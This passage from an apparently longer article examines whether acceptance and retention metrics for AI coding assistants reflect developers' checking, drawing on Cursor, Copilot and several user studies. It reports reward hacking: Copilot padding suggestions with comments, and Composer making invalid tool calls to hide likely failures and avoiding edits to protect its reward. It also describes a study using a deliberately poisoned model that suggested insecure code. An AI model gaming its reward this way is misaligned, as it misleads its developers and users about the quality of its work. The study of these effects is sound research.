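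The method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version no longer reflect how the current one behaves. Cursor therefore released a new version to users and collected their reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. An acceptance rate measured over a week of this training would combine reactions to dozens of slightly different models.

The finished model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). GitHub has published similar figures for three 2025 releases of Copilot's next edit suggestions, comparing each with the version it replaced.

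| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The last column is calculated as if both versions had the same number of chances to make a suggestion, and it doesn't account for the length of suggestions. Of these releases, Copilot's April model raised the acceptance rate least but was the only one that clearly increased the number of accepted suggestions. The others may still have been improvements, because developers got about as much from the tool with fewer interruptions. GitHub made its May model offer suggestions less often after developers complained of too many. An administrator who saw the acceptance rate rise by a quarter that month would probably have been wrong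 to take it as a sign that developers trusted the tool more.

The reward also depends on how carefully developers check. Of the two developers who each accept 80% of suggestions, the one who never checks accepts 80% of the wrong ones, and the one who always checks accepts 12%. Under the simplified reward, a wrong suggestion gets an average of 0.55 from the first developer and −0.13 from the second. If each supplies half of the reactions, the average is 0.21, so showing the wrong suggestion brings a higher reward than showing nothing. With these invented numbers, this holds as long as more than about a fifth of reactions come from developers who never check.

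Correct suggestions would still receive a higher reward, averaging 0.61, so training would favour correct code to some extent. That advantage comes entirely from the developer who checks, because the other developer rewards correct and incorrect code equally.

### GitHub's change of target

A model optimized for acceptance can also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting less code at a time. Ziegler and colleagues had already described how an assistant could do this by cutting suggestions in half. Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a model trained on real acceptances would favor such fragments.

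One experiment gave a model every possible beginning of the known solutions to 164 short Python problems, from the first token to the full solution. For the solution `return np.mean(x)`, the options would include `return` alone. The model picked the option it predicted developers were most likely to accept. When it saw only the problem description, its choices were spread almost evenly across all lengths. When it also saw one or more lines of the solution, it picked an option that ended within the first fifth of the remaining code in over 60 problems, and only the first token in at least 40.

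All the options were beginnings of a correct solution, so avoiding mistakes does not explain the preference for fragments. The researchers caution that they trained the model only on suggestions Copilot had shown, which may have been short.

GitHub later reported a similar problem with Copilot. It had optimised the original version for the highest possible acceptance rate, and realised that this could favour making many short, simple suggestions. It therefore added other targets, including the number of characters that developers accept and keep. The model it announced in 2025 raised that number by 20%.

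If the goal is retained characters, a model can score higher by writing longer suggestions that are no more useful. Suppose an assistant suggests `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`, which has 24 characters, and puts the comment `# Return the average of the numbers` on the line above. Few developers would bother to delete a harmless comment. One who keeps both lines retains 60 characters instead of 24, but the function still fails on an empty list.

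Something like this happened when GitHub trained its model. An early version learned to write longer completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking, which means that a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. GitHub added penalties for unnecessary comments. It doesn't say which part of the reward caused the problem, so retained characters are only a likely cause. Before release, GitHub also checks whether suggested code builds and passes tests, which gives it evidence of correctness independent of developers' reactions.

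### Training an agent on edits that persist

Cursor judges its coding agent partly by retention. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from the user's replies whether the user is satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as satisfaction, and pasting in a stack trace (the report a program prints when it crashes) counts as dissatisfaction.

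Cursor also trains the agent's model, Composer, on users' live reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version about every five hours, after checking it against a set of test tasks. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

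Composer learned two ways to protect its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. One way was therefore to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failure never counted. Cursor fixed this by penalising invalid calls.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Without that change, the remaining edits could have looked more durable because the model was avoiding risky ones, much as a display filter raises the acceptance rate by hiding the suggestions most likely to be rejected.

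The Composer researchers argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use than in simulated tasks, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. The argument is sound for failures that users notice quickly, and the two tricks above were discovered, but it is weaker for faults that nobody looks for. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, whereas the mistake in `charge` stays hidden until a customer spends exactly $100. Until then, the function counts as a success on both of Cursor's measures.

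Some faults could improve the score. Code that catches and silently ignores every error, like the block Claude Code wrote for ArchiveBox, gives the user no stack trace to paste into a reply. Cursor does not report that Composer learned to write such code, but neither persistence nor users' replies would reliably discourage it.

### Acceptance rate as a management target

Managers can create a similar incentive for people. Suppose a developer accepts 300 of 1,000 suggestions and her company sets a target of 50%. She can reach it by accepting another 200 and deleting them immediately, or by switching the assistant off for the languages in which it does badly. Her score also falls whenever she spots a mistake and rejects the suggestion. A retention target would discourage her from accepting suggestions only to delete them, but it would also count against her whenever she accepted a faulty suggestion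 and rewrote it.

LeadDev reports that some engineering leaders have set mandates for AI use, sometimes for acceptance rate. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog warns in the article that such mandates could lead developers to accept more code to look productive. This is a prediction, and none of the companies in the article measured how often it happens.

The closest measurement is of a target for the number of queries, rather than for acceptance or retention. Gong, Hou and colleagues (*When Less Is More*, 2026) studied a medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 office, sales and research staff to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. The researchers had access to the queries, 31% of which were repeats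 or had nothing to do with work.

The company later halved the target at different times in different branches, which let the researchers compare them. Monthly queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. Monthly sales among sales staff rose by 7%. The original mandate did have some benefit, since only 14.8% of employees had tried the assistant before it and another 31.2% tried it in its first month.

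These employees were not accepting code, and few software companies are likely to fine developers for rejecting suggestions. But pressing Tab takes less effort than inventing a query. Acceptances made only to raise the count would also be harder for a company to spot than repeated queries, because the repetition is visible in the text.

People who defend acceptance dashboards mostly make modest claims for them. Sabrina Farmer of GitLab told LeadDev that a company paying for a tool needs to know whether people engage with it, and she expects other measures to supplement acceptance rate. Arbel himself says that any signal is better than none in the early stages of adoption. Tacho, in *AI acceptance rate*, calls the measure the new "lines of code", easy to collect and misuse, but still sees a role for it when a company is evaluating a tool. Her employer, DX, sells a broader set of measurements,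 so she has a commercial reason to find this one inadequate.

GitHub sensibly advises administrators to look for patterns across several measures, and its guide to judging a Copilot trial pairs acceptance rate with surveys. However, its explanations for changes in the rate all concern the tool. Its dashboard guide attributes a fall in acceptance to poorly matched suggestions, workflow friction or configuration problems. If the rate fell because a team had started to read suggestions more closely and reject more of the bad ones, an administrator using the guide could mistake this for a configuration problem.

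Amazon's recent guidance to its engineers shows how hard it is to monitor a metric without making it a target. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026), the company accepts that AI use and code activity can be useful signals, but warns that making them targets may add cost or complexity. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that the underlying memo invites engineers to report where AI does not help, but also recommends monitoring the lowest tenth of adopters. If a company ranked developers by acceptance rate and monitored the lowest tenth, that group could include a developer who rejected most suggestions because she found they were wrong.

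## Studies that compare the logs with direct evidence of checking

Researchers need separate evidence of checking to find out which logged measures reflect it. They have used planted mistakes, eye tracking, screen recordings, the security of the finished program and tests of developers' understanding. Most of these studies are small, and several took place in classrooms or laboratories.

### How planted mistakes reveal checking

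In a planted-error study, researchers mix suggestions they know are wrong with the tool's ordinary ones, then calculate separate acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions. These rates distinguish the two developers who each accept 80% overall, because the one who never checks accepts 80% of the wrong suggestions and the one who always checks accepts 12%.

In the notation of the earlier formula, the gap between the two rates is

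acceptance of right suggestions − acceptance of wrong suggestions = *v*(*h* − *m*)

The habit of accepting unchecked suggestions, *u*, adds the same amount to both rates, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. The gap is 0 for the developer who never checks and 0.80 (0.92 − 0.12) for the one who always checks.

The gap still depends on both how often a developer checks and how accurately. A developer who checked every suggestion as accurately as the programmers who judged AI-written assertions would accept 74% of right suggestions and 51% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.23. A developer who checked only 29% of suggestions, but as accurately as the careful developer above, would have the same gap. A company can therefore infer from a small gap that mistakes are getting through, but not whether its developers need to check more often or more accurately.

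### Clover's attention checks

*To Tab or Not to Tab* describes Clover, a VS Code completion tool for students that suggests one line at a time. Clover occasionally suggests a wrong line deliberately, such as `count--` (subtract one) when the student needs `count++` (add one), and logs the student's response. A student who accepts the wrong line fails an attention check.

The researchers analysed 55 students in a second programming course at Temple University. The students had up to an hour for a standard exercise called the rainfall problem, and nobody told them about the planted lines. Clover sorted their responses to suggestions into five kinds:

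| Response | Definition | Average per student | Students who did it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab accept | Presses Tab and does not immediately change the code | 17.1 | 45 |
| Slow accept | Types out the suggestion character by character | 1.3 | 34 |
| Accept then modify | Presses Tab and immediately edits the code | 17.7 | 49 |
| Accept then delete | Presses Tab and immediately deletes the code | 0.6 | 19 |
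| Ignore | Does something else, such as typing different code | 36.3 | 55 |

Clover divides each of the first four counts by the number of suggestions shown, and calculates overall acceptance and rejection rates. It also records how often students ran their code, how many of the exercise's 26 tests they passed, and what share of attention checks they failed. It measures dwell time as the time from a suggestion's appearance to the student's next action.

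In Clover, only the first two rows of the table count as acceptances, and they make up about 25% of suggestions. A log that counted every press of Tab would show an acceptance rate of nearly 50% for the same behaviour.

Students with higher Tab acceptance rates failed more attention checks. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.73. Students with longer dwell times failed somewhat fewer checks (−0.26), but with only 55 students, this correlation falls just short of statistical significance.

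The correlation of 0.73 is partly due to the definitions, because a student fails a check by accepting a planted line. Suppose three students never read suggestions and accept 20%, 50% and 80% of them. They would fail about 20%, 50% and 80% of the checks, so acceptance and failure rates would correlate almost perfectly. The result is still informative, because if students with high acceptance rates had mostly been careful and found the suggestions good, they would have rejected the planted lines, and the correlation would have been weak or negative.

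In this class, a high Tab acceptance rate was a fairly good sign that a student was accepting suggestions indiscriminately. That may not hold for professionals, whose rates also vary with their language, project and experience. The study covers one exercise at one university, in a course that normally bans generative AI. A correlation across students also doesn't show that making a student wait longer before pressing Tab would help her catch more mistakes.

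Failed checks correlated only weakly with tests passed on the exercise (−0.17). Students who ran their code more often also tended to fail more checks, perhaps because some accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to find problems. Clover counts a planted line as rejected if the student edits it straight away, but it still counts the check as failed if the student corrects the line several minutes later, so its attention checks miss some deferred checking.

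### Time before acceptance and eye movements

Dwell time is hard to interpret even alongside attention checks, because an experienced programmer may recognise a bad suggestion at once and a beginner may stare at it without understanding it. Clover's average dwell time of 12.2 seconds also includes suggestions that students ignored.

*HiLDe* (2025) tests an assistant that shows users alternatives to the code the model considers most likely. Participants took longer to accept completions than they did with an ordinary assistant, which the researchers treat as a sign of more critical evaluation. Participants' comments give this some support, since users of the ordinary assistant more often assumed that code the model suggested frequently must be correct. But the new interface also gave people more to read, which would delay acceptance even if they thought no harder.

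Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of what a developer looked at. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) combined eye tracking with a record of editor actions. Participants often looked back and forth between the code and its comments. Some used commands that jump to a function's definition or find every place that uses it, and some paused the program at chosen lines and stepped through it.

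An ordinary editor log could include those commands. They are better evidence of checking than a long pause, because a developer only uses them when interested in a particular piece of code. They would still not record checking by people like the participant who said, "I typically stare at the code". Participants in the study had to find and repair faults, so it shows how developers check code, but not how often they do so unprompted.

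### Insecure suggestions for professional developers

For *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 professional developers from three companies and divided them into three groups of ten. One group had a tool that completed code as they typed, another had a tool that wrote code from a description, and the third had no AI tool. The researchers had altered the model behind both tools so that it suggested insecure code for the study's three tasks.

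The table gives the percentage of developers whose program contained each flaw, with the percentage who took it from the tool's suggestion in brackets.

| Flaw | Completion tool | Generation tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) | 11% |
| Database query that an outsider could alter | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) | 90% |
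| System command that an outsider could alter | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) | 20% |

Nine of the ten developers in the group without a tool wrote an insecure database query on their own, so the nine developers in the generation group who accepted one may have read it and seen nothing wrong. The results for the weak encryption mode are better evidence about checking, because developers rarely chose that mode without a tool's suggestion.

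Knowing about security did not reliably protect people either. Three of the four security specialists in the generation group kept the suggested encryption key. In the completion group, one specialist first chose a secure encryption mode but accepted the insecure mode while trying to fix an unrelated error. He may have stopped checking for security while he was checking whether the program ran.

Part of the gap between the tools probably arose because the completion group saw fewer insecure suggestions, not because of a difference in checking. Many developers in that group copied code from the web, and the tool made no suggestion when they pasted a finished snippet. The percentages count developers, not suggestions shown, so they don't adjust for how many insecure suggestions each group saw.

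### Copying and editing compared with security

An earlier experiment compared logged copying with the security of the final program, without planting any mistakes. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, a set of short security-related tasks. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model of that period, and the other 14 could not. The software logged each prompt and response, and counted an acceptance when a participant copied a response into the editor.

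| Task | Responses copied, no security experience | Responses copied, security experience | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt text | 22.4% | 9.2% | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 15.0% | 16.7% | 3% | 21% |
| Restrict access to files | 5.0% | 4.7% | 12% | 29% |
| Add a database entry | 25.3% | 6.7% | 36% | 50% |

A fifth task, in the language C, showed no clear difference in security, and nobody copied a response directly.

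People with security experience copied much less on two of the four tasks, which is consistent with their being more critical. In the file task, participants copied only about 5% of responses, but just 12% of those with AI solved it securely, so a low copying rate did not mean secure code. Participants sent an average of 4.6 prompts per task, so a participant could discard several responses and still base the whole answer on the last one.

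Perry and colleagues also found that participants were more likely to use the assistant's output when their prompt already contained code, including code from the assistant's previous response. Participants who ended up with secure answers built prompts on earlier responses much less often, so a long exchange with an assistant was not in itself a sign of careful work.

Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their code was secure. On every task, participants with AI gave their answers higher security ratings, on average, than participants without it. Within the AI group, those who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones. One participant added a missing import after an error message, wrote tests that his code passed, and submitted an insecure answer. A log of test runs would correctly show that he had checked the code, but he had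 tested only whether it worked.

Large edits seemed to be a better sign. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from the assistant's closest response. That is a share of the secure answers, not of the heavily edited ones, and insecure answers ranged from nearly identical to very different. An answer that someone wrote entirely by hand would also count as heavily edited, so the figure partly reflects people who did not use the assistant's code.

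A much larger study shows that successful checking can also lead to tiny edits. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,636 sessions from 917 students learning C at the University of Auckland. When an AI model wrote a correct program, the software had a model add a fault, such as counting each negative number twice. The software used the altered program only if the program compiled and failed the exercise's hidden tests.

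When a planted fault was the first problem in a session, 68% of students began by editing the code, and 92% of those got it working without sending another prompt. The median edit distance was 4 characters, compared with 24 when the model's own code had failed, often because the prompt had described the task badly. Like the one-character correction to `charge`, most of these repairs would leave the code "mostly unchanged" by Copilot's test.

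These students knew that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the software showed them when a test failed. The study is good evidence of how people repair code once they know it is wrong, but it does not measure how often they would have accepted the code if they had not known.

### Screen recordings and developers' own reports

In the trial of experienced open-source developers by Becker and colleagues, screen recordings showed that reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of the time. Cursor's records were available for 13 of the 16 developers and showed that those developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations. This is probably a per-line rate, because the records counted suggested and accepted lines. Of the developers, 75% said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

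These figures are consistent with careful checking, and the projects had high standards for new code. Rejections were also stronger evidence of checking than they are for inline completions, because developers often reviewed, tested or modified code before rejecting it. One developer used AI to work on a problem for at least an hour before discarding all the changes. But the figures are averages for the group, so they cannot show whether the developers who accepted less also reviewed more.

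The claim about reading every line needs some caution, because the same developers estimated that AI had shortened their tasks by 20% when it had lengthened them by 19%. Remembering whether one reads code may be easier than estimating time saved, but conscientious developers would also like to say that they read every line.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* analysed 527 accounts from scientists who program. The scientists' confidence in their evaluation of AI code had no reliable association with the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task.

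### Testing what developers understood

A quiz can show whether developers understood the code, but they may have understood it without checking it for mistakes. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Both groups then took a quiz on the library, without using AI. According to Anthropic, where the researchers worked, the group that learned with AI averaged 50% and the group that learned without it averaged 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults.

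The researchers watched the recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant. Developers who delegated the tasks to it averaged 39% on the quiz, while those who had it generate code and then worked to understand that code averaged 86%. An acceptance log could look much the same for both groups, because both took code from the assistant and the difference between them came afterwards, as it does in deferred checking.

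Only 26 people had access to the assistant, about four per pattern on average, so each pattern's score is very uncertain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that the researchers identified the patterns afterwards and that participants chose their own way of working. More capable or curious developers may have asked more questions and would have scored better anyway.

### The costs of planting mistakes

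The results of a planted-error study depend on which mistakes the researchers choose. Almost any programmer who reads `count--` where the count should increase will notice the error, so accepting it is good evidence of inattention. But a developer who doesn't know that an encryption mode is insecure may accept it even after reading the code carefully. A realistic study would need mistakes like those the tool makes, including some that are hard to see, and a comparison with what developers write unaided.

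Most such studies also require deception. Temple University's ethics board approved Clover's hidden checks, which would have been pointless if students had known about them. The Auckland students received a warning, but it probably made them more careful than usual. Oh and colleagues switched off the server behind their published editor extension so that other programmers would not receive insecure code.

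A company that planted mistakes in code suggestions would have to keep them out of its products. It could remove each mistake as soon as a developer accepted it, but then it would not learn whether she would have caught it later. If it waited until she tried to commit the code, she would have time to read and run it, but the software would have to find the planted line even if she had moved or edited it. The same difficulties affect measures of retention.

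Planted mistakes must also be rare enough not to change how people work. If a company planted one in every 200 suggestions and a developer saw 100 suggestions a day, collecting 20 results for her would take 40 working days. Planting mistakes more often would produce results sooner, but she might start to distrust the tool and check more than usual. A team of 50 developers would produce 25 results a day, enough to follow the team's average within weeks but not to judge any one developer.
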